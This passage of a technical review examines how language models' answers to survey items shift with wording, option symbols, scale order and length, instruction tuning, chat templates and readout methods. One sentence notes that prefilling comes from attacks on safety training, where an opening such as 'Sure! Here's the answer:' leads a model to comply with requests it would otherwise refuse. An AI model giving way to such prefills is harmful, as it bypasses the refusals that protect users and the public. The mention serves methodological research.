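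The researchers calculated how far a model's average rating was above the human average, separately for forward-keyed and reverse-keyed statements. They expressed each difference in standard deviations of people's scores on an index of general agreement. A tendency to agree should raise both of the model's averages. A drift towards the midpoint should lower the forward-keyed average and raise the reverse-keyed one, because people generally agree with forward-keyed statements and disagree with reverse-keyed ones.

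| Model | Forward-keyed | Reverse-keyed |
|---|---|---|
| Solar Decide Flash | +3.41 | +3.68 |
| Kev 4B | +0.18 | +2.95 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | −0.85 | +6.20 |
| Median of 47 text-writing models | −1.20 | +1.40 |

Solar Decide Flash agrees too much with every statement, and the text-writing models' answers tend to drift toward the midpoint. Kev 4B and Microsoft-Decision-1 make almost all their errors on reverse-keyed statements. For example, Microsoft-Decision-1 rated "I usually resist new ideas" 3.86 on average, while people rated it 1.86. The researchers think misreading explains these errors better than a general tendency to agree does.

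This can't be determined from averages alone, because a fixed preference for answering 4 would have a similar effect. People rate forward-keyed statements two points higher than reverse-keyed ones, and if the 1.86 is typical, they rate forward-keyed statements at nearly 4. Always answering 4 would leave the forward-keyed average almost unchanged and raise the reverse-keyed average by about two points.

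The spread of a model's probabilities can also help explain why it settles on one answer. If a model reads every statement correctly but has a preference for "agree", its probabilities should be concentrated for forward-keyed items, where the content and the preference favour the same answer, and more spread out for reverse-keyed items, where they conflict. *Probable but Not Valid* reports that twelve of the fourteen decision models were less certain on reverse-keyed items, although the difference was negligible for one of the twelve. This fits correct reading plus a preference for agreement, but difficulty with negation could also make a model less certain. Microsoft-Decision-1 was about equally certain on both kinds of item, which better fits either a complete misreading or a preference so strong that the wording hardly matters.

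Large commercial models can misread questions too. Hasan and colleagues compared questions beginning "Is it incorrect that" or "Is it invalid to conclude that" with versions using "not correct" and "not valid". Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.5% correct on the first wording to 17.5% on the second, and answered "yes" far more often. English speakers may also find "Is it not correct that…?" ambiguous, since it can be a request for confirmation. Qwen3-0.6B, which gives the same answer to almost every question, changed by less than one point, as one would expect if its preference for that answer outweighs the effect of the wording.

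### Instruction tuning and arbitrary choices

A request for a random number gives no reason to favor one number over another, so the content term should be about zero and the preference should be visible on its own. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, none larger than 8 billion parameters, by asking for "a random integer between 1 and" some maximum and for a reply with only the number.

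Earlier studies collected many replies and counted the answers. Ansari instead calculated each number's probability from the model's token probabilities, including the probability that the reply ends after that number. Otherwise, the probability of 1 would include replies that continue to 17. Ansari prefilled the tuned models' replies with "Answer: " so that the number would come next, and showed the base models two worked examples, whose answers were 4 and 9.

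In all 15 pairs of base and tuned models that gave usable answers, the tuned model spread its probability less evenly. Ansari measures unevenness as the share of probability that would have to move to make all numbers equally likely. For numbers from 1 to 30, tuning raised it from 0.145 to 0.260 in SmolLM2-1.7B, the smallest increase, and from 0.135 to 0.966 in Gemma-3-4B, almost the maximum. The tuned Gemma model gave the number 17 a probability of 0.9996, while the base version gave it slightly less than an even share.

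Tuning made the models settle on a number, but their favourite in this range differed between models, and the base version's favourite did not predict it. Gemma-3-1B favoured 30 before tuning and 15 after, while Llama-3.1-8B went from 25 to 14.

Between 1 and 5 they agreed much more. The figures below count each combination of model and prompt format separately, so a tuned model can appear both with and without the prefill:

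| Numbers from 1 to 5 | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations where 3 was the favourite | 13 of 16 | 30 of 33 |
| Median unevenness (maximum 0.80) | 0.178 | 0.680 |
| Probability of 1, relative to the average of 2, 3 and 4 | 0.60 | 0.0001 |
| Probability of 5, relative to the average of 2, 3 and 4 | 0.60 | 0.0007 |

The preference for 3 was thus already common before tuning, and tuning made it much stronger. In the additive model, if one number were favoured and the others were equally likely, the base median would correspond roughly to a *b* of 0.9 and the tuned median to 3.4. A statement that adds 1.2 to "4" would overcome a preference of 0.9 but not one of 3.4. The other numbers are not equally likely in practice, since tuned models almost never choose 1 or 5.

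These are requests for random numbers, so the link to midpoint answers on Likert scales is only a hypothesis. Many models do also overuse the midpoint in surveys. *Probable but Not Valid* found that the median text-writing model chose an end of the scale for only 3% of items, compared with 27% among people. But a model asked for a random number may favour 3 because it looks more random than 1 or 5. Ansari cites psychologists who proposed a similar explanation for why people avoid the ends of a range. Survey items don't call for a random-looking answer, and on most five-step scales 3 also means "neither agree nor disagree".

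Another possible explanation, raised but untested in the same audit, is that training a model for use as an assistant rewards moderate answers. The model would then prefer the middle option for its meaning and should still choose it if letters replaced the digits, whereas a preference for the digit 3 itself should disappear.

Ansari's results also seem to conflict with those of *RBCorr*, where tuned models usually spread their answers more evenly over the labels than base models did. The tasks may explain the difference, since the *RBCorr* questions have content that a tuned model can use and random-number requests don't. Tuning could strengthen both a model's reaction to content and its preference for certain answers when content is lacking. A tuned model would then do well on factual questions and still give the same answer to a whole series of opinion items, if its training had given it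 little basis for answering any of them.

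## Which changes of wording and layout move the answers most?

Changing the task instruction or the set of answer symbols usually shifts the survey answers of small instruction-tuned models more than paraphrasing the statement does. Schwager and colleagues found this by varying four parts of the prompt in a single experiment. They kept the order of the options fixed, but other researchers have found that reversing it also has a large effect. Researchers agree less on whether instruction tuning makes answers steadier, partly because their studies tested different kinds of change.

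The experiment covered 13 instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen3, Ministral and Gemma families. Each model completed two questionnaires with five-step Likert scales. The Big Five Inventory has 44 items on five broad personality traits, and the Short Dark Triad measures narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. The models answered as five invented people, one of whom is 28, likes street photography and yoga, and puts off reviewing her finances. The researchers prepared five versions of each of four parts of the prompt, all intended to mean the same thing:

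| Part of the prompt | Versions |
|---|---|
| Persona wording | The same person described in different words |
| Task instruction | Five ways of asking for a rating, most of them adapted from earlier studies |
| Item wording | "Is talkative", "Has a lot to say", "Is often chatting" and two others |
| Option symbol | 1–5, I–V, A–E, a–e or x1–x5 |

Four parts of the prompt have five versions each, which gives 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 prompts for one person and one item, or 3,125 for all five people. Ideally, only a change of person would affect the answer. A shift caused by any of the other four parts is a prompt artifact, a change in the answers without a change in the prompt's meaning.

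### Measuring how far the answers move

Schwager and colleagues recorded the probabilities of all five options for every prompt. To compare two prompts, they used the 1-Wasserstein distance, which treats probability as a pile of sand on each option and measures the least work needed to turn one set of piles into the other. Moving all the probability by one step costs 1, and moving half of it by two steps also costs 1. On a five-step scale, the distance is

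*W* = |*F*(1) − *G*(1)| + |*F*(2) − *G*(2)| + |*F*(3) − *G*(3)| + |*F*(4) − *G*(4)|,

where *F*(*k*) is the probability of option *k* or any lower option under the first prompt, and *G*(*k*) is the same quantity under the second.

Suppose a model gives option 3 a probability of 0.6 and option 4 a probability of 0.4 under one prompt, but gives 0.2 to 3, 0.5 to 4 and 0.3 to 5 under another. The cumulative probabilities differ by 0.4 at option 3 and by 0.3 at option 4, which add up to a distance of 0.7 steps. The means also differ by 0.7 here, but the distance can be large even when the means are equal. If a model puts all its probability on 3 under one prompt and splits it evenly between 2 and 4 under another, the mean is 3 both times and the distance is 1 step.

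The average pairwise distance is the mean of *W* over all pairs of the 625 prompts. It would be 0 if changing the prompt had no effect. Its maximum is about 2, which it would reach if the model gave all the probability to answer 1 under half of the prompts and to answer 5 under the other half. A program that picked one answer at random for each prompt and gave it all the probability would average about 1.6.

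A large distance between prompts can exist alongside complete score collapse. Imagine a model that gives these answers under five versions of a prompt:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Prompt 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Prompt 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Prompt 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Prompt 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Within each prompt, the variance across items is zero and the modal share is 1.0. Of the ten pairs of prompts, two give the same answer, six differ by one step and two differ by two steps, so the average pairwise distance is 1.0. A researcher who used only prompt 1 would report that the model is neutral, while one who used only prompt 4 would report that it strongly agrees with everything.

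### Results for thirteen small models

The average distances were between half a step and slightly more than one step. The last column shows the standard deviation of the Big Five distance across the 220 combinations of persona and item.

| Model | Big Five | Dark Triad | Variation between combinations (Big Five) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.053 | 1.058 | 0.029 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.718 | 0.874 | 0.170 |
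| Qwen3-4B | 0.603 | 0.752 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.626 | 0.784 | 0.187 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.579 | 0.728 | 0.286 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.815 | 0.803 | 0.039 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.682 | 0.752 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.583 | 0.724 | 0.145 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.504 | 0.516 | 0.111 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.638 | 0.759 | 0.157 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.592 | 0.740 | 0.185 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.542 | 0.815 | 0.257 |
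| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.643 | 0.877 | 0.238 |

Larger models gave steadier answers in the Llama family and, for the most part, in the Qwen3 family. Most of the improvement in Qwen3 came below 4 billion parameters, and the 14-billion version's answers still moved by more than half a step on average. The trend was reversed in the Ministral and Gemma families, where the smallest versions' answers moved least.

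The last column hints at collapse in Qwen3-0.6B, though the paper does not discuss this. The model's answers moved by nearly the same distance for every persona and item, as would be expected if the instruction and symbols set its answer and the statement had hardly any influence, as in the five-prompt example. Qwen3-14B's distances varied about ten times as much, so the effect of a new prompt depended heavily on the persona and the statement. The distances alone do not prove that Qwen3-0.6B collapsed, because the answers to two items can differ and still move equally far.

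The researchers also changed one of the prompt's four parts at a time and held the others fixed. In almost all the models, changing the task instruction or the option symbols moved the answers more than rewording the persona or the item. Qwen models were especially sensitive to the instruction and Llama models to the symbols. Unlike the smaller Qwen3 models, Qwen3-14B was also unusually sensitive to the wording of the items. If a larger model's answers depend more on the statement, they may also depend more on its wording.

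Personality scores should not depend on whether the scale runs from 1 to 5 or from A to E, so the large effect of symbols is hard to excuse. The effect of the instructions is more debatable. Schwager and colleagues consider the five versions equivalent almost by definition, but the versions differ in more than style. One tells the model to respond in a way that matches its description, and another includes an example about enjoying time with other people. Some list the options before the statement and others after it. Part of the instruction effect may therefore come from a reminder of the persona or from the layout. The effect still matters in practice, because a researcher could easily have chosen any of the five.

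The persona descriptions have a similar problem. In the original text, the 28-year-old only procrastinates on financial reviews, but one rewritten version gives her "financial struggles" and omits her age. That version could reasonably change an answer about worry. If the persona rewrites are too loose, their measured effect is too large, which makes it more striking that symbols and instructions usually had a larger effect.

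### Comparing prompt effects with persona effects

A shift of half a step would matter less if switching to a different person moved the answers by two steps. Schwager and colleagues therefore calculated how much of the variation in the answers each part of the prompt explains. For one item, they squared the distances between all pairs of the 3,125 prompts, added them up and divided by 3,125. They then repeated the calculation using only pairs that share the same version of one part, such as the same symbols, dividing by the number of prompts in each group. If *T* is the first total and *S*(*k*) is the total that remains within the versions of part *k*, then the share of variation explained by that part is

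*R*²(*k*) = (*T* − *S*(*k*)) / *T*.

The artifact share compares the four parts that should not matter with the one that should:

artifact share = sum of *R*² for the four artifact parts / (that sum + *R*² for the persona).

If the symbols explain 20% of the variation, the instruction 15%, the item wording 3%, the persona wording 2% and the choice of persona 10%, the artifact share is 40/50, or 80%. The calculation excludes the other half of the variation, which comes from combinations of parts, for example when letters raise agreement under one instruction and lower it under another. Schwager and colleagues found such combinations accounted for a large part of the variation.

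The formula adds up four artifact parts and compares the total with a single persona part, so the artifact share can easily pass 50%. If all five parts explained equal amounts, it would be 80%. A share above 50% means that the four artifact parts together explain more than the persona, though each alone may explain less.

In the two smallest models, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B, the persona explained almost none of the variation. The instruction had the largest effect in the Qwen model, while the option symbol had the largest effect in the Llama model. The persona explained more of the variation in larger models, but even at 14 billion parameters some Big Five items had an artifact share above 50%. On the Short Dark Triad, the median item's artifact share was between 80% and 100% in most models.

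Schwager and colleagues say that a small model "collapses" when the persona no longer affects its answers. This is the loss of variation between simulated people described earlier, not score collapse. Their calculation doesn't compare answers across items, so a model that answered 2 to every item as one person and 4 to every item as another would show a strong persona effect despite complete score collapse for each person. Both failures would occur together if all five people gave the constant answers in the five-prompt example, and the artifact share would then be 100%.

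The personas may partly explain the high artifact shares. Knowing that someone likes yoga and photography doesn't help much in predicting whether they are manipulative or seek revenge, so even an excellent imitator would have little basis for answering. Schwager and colleagues suggest this is one reason the Short Dark Triad did worse. More detailed descriptions might reduce the artifact share without making the model any less sensitive to symbols, because the share also falls when the persona's effect grows.

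The experiment also had no human comparison group. People's answers shift somewhat with the format of a questionnaire, and without such a group the experiment cannot show how much larger the models' shifts are. The researchers took the models' answers from token probabilities, which some critics believe exaggerates sensitivity to prompts. They also did not test two common choices, namely where the persona appears in the prompt and whether the options run from disagreement to agreement or the reverse.

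### Reversing the options

Researchers reverse a scale in two ways, and the results do not mean the same thing. In the first, each label moves with its text, so "1 = very important" goes from the top of the list to the bottom. In the second, the labels stay in place and only the texts move, so 1 now means "not important at all". Three simple habits would respond to these changes as follows:

| Habit | Labels move with their texts | Labels stay, texts move |
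|---|---|---|
| Always choose the label 4 | Same meaning as before | Opposite meaning |
| Always choose the last line | Opposite meaning | Opposite meaning |
| Always choose "very important" | Same meaning as before | Same meaning as before |

The first method isolates a preference for a position. The second, like the shuffled true-or-false test described earlier, can't separate that preference from any preference for a label.

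Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) used the first method in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*. They gave nine instruction-tuned models 62 questions, with answer scales of various lengths, from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. Each model answered each question 25 times in its original form and 25 times in each changed form, for a total of 167,400 answers.

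All nine models chose the original first option more often when it moved to the end of the list. The increase ranged from 5% to more than twentyfold, the latter in Llama-3.1-8B. That jump partly reflects a small starting count, since a few extra answers can multiply the total for an option that a model almost never chooses. The consistent direction across models from several developers is stronger evidence of a bias toward the end of the list than the size of any one increase.

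*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found an effect in the same direction in the small model Phi-3-mini. Reversing the scale moved its average answers by about 0.20 after normalisation. If the normalised scale runs from 0 to 1, that is 0.8 points on a five-point scale, about as large as the average pairwise distances in the smaller models above. The paper notes that order effects in human surveys are generally modest.

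*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) used the second method, keeping the labels fixed and reversing the option texts, and compared it with other changes to the template. In three instruction-tuned models, changing the labels or order of the options altered more answers than reframing the question did, and a template with reversed options caused the most disagreement in each. This agrees with the result for symbols in the personality experiment and suggests that option order is also among the changes that affect answers most.

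Rupprecht and colleagues also measured the percentage of questions on which a model's 25 answers had an identical distribution before and after a change. The table shows the results for four of their changes to the answer options. The "plea" was a sentence telling the model that the question was very important to the research and that it had better not refuse to answer.

| Model | Order reversed | Scale switched between odd and even | "Don't know" removed | Plea added |
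|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 3% | 11% | 11% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10% | 16% | 11% | 10% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 53% | 45% | 81% | 79% |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 47% | 55% | 68% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 68% | 53% | 81% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32% | 45% | 48% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 27% | 39% | 35% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50% | 60% | 73% | 82% |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 69% | 55% | 76% | 74% |

Reversing the order of the answer options or adding or removing a middle option usually changed the answers more than removing "don't know" or adding the plea. Rupprecht and colleagues conclude that larger models are generally more robust. This pattern is clear within the Llama family, but Mistral-7B gave the same answer after reversal on more questions than the 70-billion-parameter Llama did.

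An exact match is a strict test for any model that answers with some randomness. If a model chose between two options with equal probability and a change of prompt had no effect on it, two sets of 25 answers would have identical counts only about 11% of the time, which is also Llama-3.2-1B's highest score in the table. The smaller models gave more random answers, so part of their apparent sensitivity may be chance. A second run of the unchanged questions would have shown how much, but the design included only one run. Comparisons between columns for the same model are safer, because its randomness affects every column.

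Changes to the question text also mattered in this study. Paraphrasing a whole question usually changed more answers than replacing five words with synonyms, and random wrong letters did more harm than swapping two letters within a word. Every model except Phi-3.5-mini was least robust when a paraphrase was combined with a reversed scale. Researchers who test one change at a time may therefore underestimate the combined effect of two ordinary choices. The large unexplained share in the personality experiment also suggests this.

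### Changing the length of the scale

Most models gave fewer identical distributions on ten-point scales than on four-point scales. Some of this drop is expected, because a longer scale offers more ways for two sets of answers to differ. Rupprecht and colleagues also compared four-point scales with five-point ones and found that every model's average answer moved closer to the centre when a middle option was available. On scales with eleven options, every model except Llama-3.2-1B chose the middle more often than any other answer.

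In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) tested scales of 2, 4, 5, 9 and 10 points on three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. They ran each scale in both directions, with 1 meaning either strong agreement or strong disagreement. The number of points affected the answers more than the direction did, and two-point scales gave very different results from all the others. This is consistent with reversed options having large effects, because the study compared direction with scale length, not with paraphrasing.

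The format even changed which model looked most like the public. On 158 gender-related opinion questions from Pew Research Center surveys, Mistral-7B matched human answers best of the three models when it chose from the original options and worst when it rated statements on Likert scales. Gemma-3-12B showed the reverse. Merzlyakova and colleagues caution that the two tasks differ. Someone choosing between "men are better", "women are better" and "no difference" must pick one, whereas someone rating each statement separately can agree with all three. They also had to average and rescale the ratings before comparing them with human choices, which made the Likert results look closer to the human ones.

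In another part of the study, the models did not show the usual preference for the midpoint. They rated statements such as "the boy is bad at math" after reading a story that sometimes gave no evidence either way. They used the midpoint less than the researchers expected people to, and their strong ratings in opposite directions cancelled out in the average. A neutral average can therefore come from a model that rarely gives a neutral answer. The strong ratings are not necessarily stereotypes, because a strong disagreement could also be a way of rejecting an unsupported claim.

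### Does instruction tuning make answers steadier?

The early evidence was mixed. In *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared the base versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters to their chat versions. The chat versions had undergone both instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of reply people prefer. The models answered 2,578 pairs of multiple-choice questions based on Pew surveys, 50 times for each version of a question.

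Some of the changes, such as adding "Wouldn't you agree" to a question, are known to influence people. The chat models reacted less to these than the base models did, especially when the wording of the question changed. But the chat models usually reacted more to spelling errors, which people mostly read past. Among 27 comparisons with these errors where both versions of a model shifted significantly, the chat model shifted more in 21, and the chat models' effects were 68% larger on average.

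Tjuatja and colleagues averaged the changes over all questions and kept their signs, so opposite changes could cancel. A model whose answers rose by 20 draws on one question and fell by 20 on another would appear unaffected. The average therefore measures whether a change in format shifts a model's answers in a consistent direction, and a model with a small average may still give unstable answers to individual questions.

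Kandlinger, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Give Consistent Opinions?*, found that instruction-tuned models' answers varied about half as much as base models' answers. They tested both versions of eight open models on 1,235 opinion questions, giving each question five reworded answer scales and six option orders, with four styles of label. The base models favored options near the start of the list, and the labels strongly affected their answers. These models also often failed to answer in the required format and sometimes gave opposite answers to the same question.

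These studies conflict less than they seem to, because Kandlinger and colleagues changed the answer scale, while the earlier study found the clearest disadvantage of tuning with misspelled questions. *POSIX* (2024), which proposes an index of prompt sensitivity, also found that the effect of tuning depended on the kind of change. Tuned models were generally less sensitive than base models to a new template on factual multiple-choice questions, except for Mistral. Tuned models tended to be more sensitive to the other kinds of change the paper tested.

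Other results from factual tasks are mixed on whether instruction tuning makes models less sensitive to format and wording. Fierro, Li and Søgaard (2024), in *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?*, found that tuned models generally gave more consistent answers when small changes to a question kept its meaning. In *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025), tuning raised average accuracy on multiple-choice questions in nine of ten comparisons but narrowed the gap between the best and worst option-label formats, such as "B" or "II", in only five.

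Weeber and colleagues also found that base models gave far more invalid answers to rating questions than tuned models did, and that base models often listed several options instead of choosing one. This problem has little to do with opinions, so some of the improvement from tuning may only be that the model gives one valid answer. That makes a survey easier to run, but it doesn't show whether the answer depends on the statement.

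Tuning may also change answers in a way that makes a model look both steadier and more sensitive. It often concentrates probability on fewer answers, as the random-number experiments showed. As an illustration, suppose that tuning multiplies the difference between two options' logits by five, and a small change of prompt lowers the base model's difference by 0.4:

| Lead of option A over option B in the base model | Base model, fall in A out of 50 answers | Tuned model, fall in A out of 50 answers |
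|---|---|---|
| From 2.0 to 1.6 | 2.4 | less than 0.1 |
| From 0.2 to −0.2 | 5.0 | 23.1 |

The same change hardly affects the tuned model's answers when one option is well ahead, but reverses nearly half of them when the two are close. A study would therefore find that tuning helps if most of its questions produce clear favourites, and could find the opposite if many are close. This might explain why the studies disagree, but nobody has tested it, and real tuning does more than multiply logits by a constant.

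The label "instruction-tuned" also covers several stages of training, which may have different effects. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) followed OLMo-3 7B through these stages. The model's answer-order bias came to vary more from item to item during direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. An average over all items could miss this change, because the bias can favour the first option on one item and the last on another. *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency* (2026) found that many models said "yes" more often when a question invited agreement, and that some of these tendencies existed before tuning and partly survived it.

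Tuning thus seems to help most when researchers rearrange or reword the answer scale, and less when they change the question itself. Even where it helps, answers can remain very sensitive. All 13 models in the personality experiment were instruction-tuned, and their answers still moved by at least half a step on average.

Kandlinger and colleagues found that removing the labels from shuffled options made tuned models' answers more consistent. They attribute this to conflicts in linking symbols to answers, the "binding" problem described earlier. The finding fits the large effect of symbols in the personality experiment. However, a model that always chose the same answer text would also look perfectly consistent once the labels were gone.

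## How do the chat template and the readout change the answer?

Changing the chat template or the readout can change a model's answers even when the questionnaire's wording stays the same. Mistakes in either are easy to miss. For example, a wrong template can leave almost no probability on the permitted answers, but a readout that compares only those answers will still return a full set of scores. Even when both work as intended, the choice of readout affects how closely a model's answers match real people's and how much they shift when the answer options change.

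### One item in three forms

A researcher can give a model the statement "I worry about things" as a raw prompt, inside a chat template, or inside a template with a prefill, which is text placed at the start of the model's reply. The table lists the pieces of each form in the order the model receives them. It describes the template markers in words because they differ between model families.

| Piece of text | Raw prompt | Chat template | Template with prefill |
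|---|---|---|---|
| Token for the start of the text | Usually | Usually | Usually |
| System message between its own markers | No | Often | Often |
| Marker that opens the user's turn | No | Yes | Yes |
| Instruction, "I worry about things" and the options from 1 to 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Marker that ends the user's turn | No | Yes | Yes |
| Marker that opens the model's reply | No | Yes | Yes |
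| "My answer is" | No | No | Yes |

The model continues from the end of the prompt. The raw prompt ends with the line "5 = strongly agree", which another statement or a sixth option could plausibly follow. Instruction tuning normally uses the chat template's role markers, so the model has learned to answer after them.

A system message gives standing instructions for the whole conversation. Some templates insert a default one if the researcher supplies none, so one model may receive an instruction to be a helpful assistant that another doesn't. Even a short system message can determine whether a readout works. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave census questions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's service returned only the five most probable tokens. For most questions, none of the five was an answer letter unless the researchers added the system message "Please respond with a single letter."

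Reasoning models such as Qwen3 begin their replies with a reasoning block, where they write out their reasoning between two special tokens, and then answer. Researchers can turn the reasoning off by having the chat template insert a block that is already closed.

A prefill is text placed after the marker that opens the model's reply, so the model continues it as if it had already written it. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) takes the technique from attacks on AI safety training, where an opening such as "Sure! Here's the answer:" can lead a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. The paper's prefill was "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is: ".

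The template also holds any earlier questions and answers, which can affect later answers. Kreutner and colleagues asked models to play survey respondents and rate their warmth towards social groups from 0 to 100. Llama-3.2-1B's answers were on average 27.5 points from the human distribution when it received each question in a fresh context, and 18.2 points when it received all the questions in one message. Gemma-3-4B did slightly better with fresh contexts, at 16.4 points against 17.6.

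### Common errors

The simplest error is to give an instruction-tuned model the raw prompt. Using another model's template is harder to notice because the replies may look normal. The model's tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, splits that template's markers up like ordinary text. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested something similar on writing tasks by replacing the real markers with invented ones in the same layout. The output was only modestly more varied than with the real template, so the models still seemed to respond to the dialogue layout.

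A doubled start-of-text token usually occurs because the chat template already includes one and the tokeniser adds another. The reply may look normal, even though the model has received a sequence that it rarely or never saw in training. Printing the list of tokens before the run reveals the problem.

If the prompt omits the marker that opens the reply, the model's most probable next token may be that marker. In that case, a readout at that position compares the probabilities of the five answer digits, even though none of them is the most probable next token.

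Chat software often treats a prefill as a finished message and adds an end-of-turn marker, so the model no longer continues the sentence. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) describes removing this marker so that tuned models could complete sentences such as "I tossed a coin and it landed on".

The last common error concerns the space before a label. Ansari points out that most tokenisers treat a number with a leading space as a different token from the same number without one. The model's preferred form depends on whether the prompt ends at the start of a turn or in mid-sentence. Suppose that after "My answer is" a model gives these probabilities:

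| | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|
| With a leading space | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Without a space | 0.002 | 0.001 |

A readout that checks only the second row records a 3, although the model would write 4 about twice as often. Ansari avoids this by scoring both forms of every number and adding the two scores. Some tokenisers make the space a separate token, so the digit comes second and a readout of the first token misses it.

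### Readouts that fail silently

Valid mass, the share of probability on permitted answers, reveals many of these errors. For a five-step scale it is

*V* = *P*(1) + *P*(2) + *P*(3) + *P*(4) + *P*(5),

and the off-option probability is 1 − *V*. Many readouts then normalise, which means dividing each *P*(*k*) by *V* so that the five probabilities add up to 1. In the first section's example, the digits had a valid mass of 0.90, and normalising raises the probability of 3 from 0.55 to 0.61. The change is harmless there, but normalising always produces a complete distribution, however small *V* is.

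Ansari, who asked models for random numbers rather than survey answers, describes an extreme case. With its default template, Qwen3-0.6B opens its reply with the token that starts a reasoning block, at a probability of 0.99965. Valid mass fell to about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵. As an illustration, suppose that the five digits of a Likert scale shared that amount:

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
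| Before normalising | 1 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| After normalising | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The second row shows how the model would answer in the roughly one in 170 trillion replies that begin with a digit, though it looks like an ordinary survey answer with a preference for the midpoint. If a researcher read a whole questionnaire this way, every item could score 3, and the researcher might report score collapse when the model had not yet started to answer.

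Ansari closed the reasoning block for all the reported Qwen3 results. For every model, Ansari also excluded results with a valid mass below 0.0001, because the normalised distribution is then a ratio of near-zero numbers and has no meaning. This removed 1,247 of 12,325 results, about 10%. The main comparisons required a valid mass of at least 0.10, because below that the distribution describes only a small minority of the model's replies.

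Valid mass can be low even when the reasoning block is closed. Without a prefill, Qwen3-0.6B gave a bare number between 1 and 30 in only 14% of 5,000 sampled replies, close to the 15% that Ansari had calculated from the probabilities. Even with the prefill "Answer: ", Mistral-7B-Instruct had a valid mass below 0.0001 for every range of numbers. Checking valid mass also exposed a technical fault. Three Gemma models had a valid mass of zero on one of Ansari's two computers but worked on the other.

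Valid mass also limits how wrong the average answer can be. Suppose replies starting with a permitted digit mean that digit, and the other replies could give any answer from 1 to 5. The true average then lies within a range 4 × (1 − *V*) steps wide. At a valid mass of 0.90, the range is 0.4 steps wide, and in the first section's example it runs from 2.92 to 3.32. At 0.50, it is 2 steps wide, enough to include both disagreement and agreement.

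### What removing the template does

Researchers have compared answers with and without the chat template in several kinds of task, and its effect depends on the task and the model. The task most like a rating scale is in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026). Models scored invented job applicants one at a time, and the researchers compared the scores in pairs. For some pairs they knew which applicant was better qualified, and validity is the share of these pairs in which that applicant scored higher. They also rewrote the résumés without changing the qualifications, for example as polished prose, and counted how often the result of a comparison changed.

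| Model | Validity, raw prompt | Validity, template | Changed results, raw prompt | Changed results, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.622 | 0.781 | 35.7% | 29.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.321 | 0.551 | 36.3% | 28.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.287 | 0.576 | 36.3% | 45.6% |

The template improved validity in all three models. It also made the two Llama models steadier but Gemma-2-2B less steady. Chen and Xiao treat their statistical intervals as exploratory because the applicants covered only 17 occupations.

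The two lowest validity figures suggest something like score collapse. Random scores without ties would put the better applicant ahead about half the time, but Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B had validities of only 0.321 and 0.287 with the raw prompt. Frequent ties are a likely reason, because validity counts a tie as a failure. A model that gave every résumé the same score would have a validity of zero, and rewriting would never change its results. If the template made Gemma-2-2B distinguish between more applicants, part of its apparent loss of stability may come from there being more distinctions that rewriting could change.

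Repairing the format of a model's answers can also look like an improvement in ability. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) re-examined Polar, a method that skips or repeats some of a model's layers for each question. They found that, in the original setup, the apparent accuracy gain from the component that chose the layers came only from repairing the answer format. A template could similarly make more survey replies usable without making them depend more on the statements.

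Templates also make open-ended writing less varied. Yun and colleagues gave five instruction-tuned models of up to 8 billion parameters nine tasks, such as finishing stories and answering everyday questions. Output was more varied with the bare instruction than with the full template in 41 of 45 combinations of model and task. On one set of story openings, the average difference in meaning between Llama-3-8B's continuations was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it. Even the plain words "user" and "assistant", without any special markers, reduced variety. The template narrowed the range of probable tokens most clearly early in the reply, where a survey answer usually appears.

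*What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) reports a similar effect in fourteen models asked for a metaphor about time. With the chat template, most replies compared time to a river or a weaver. Without it, replies also mentioned mirrors, architects, currency and shadows. Both studies looked at how replies to the same request varied, not how replies varied across items, so they are only indirect evidence about score collapse.

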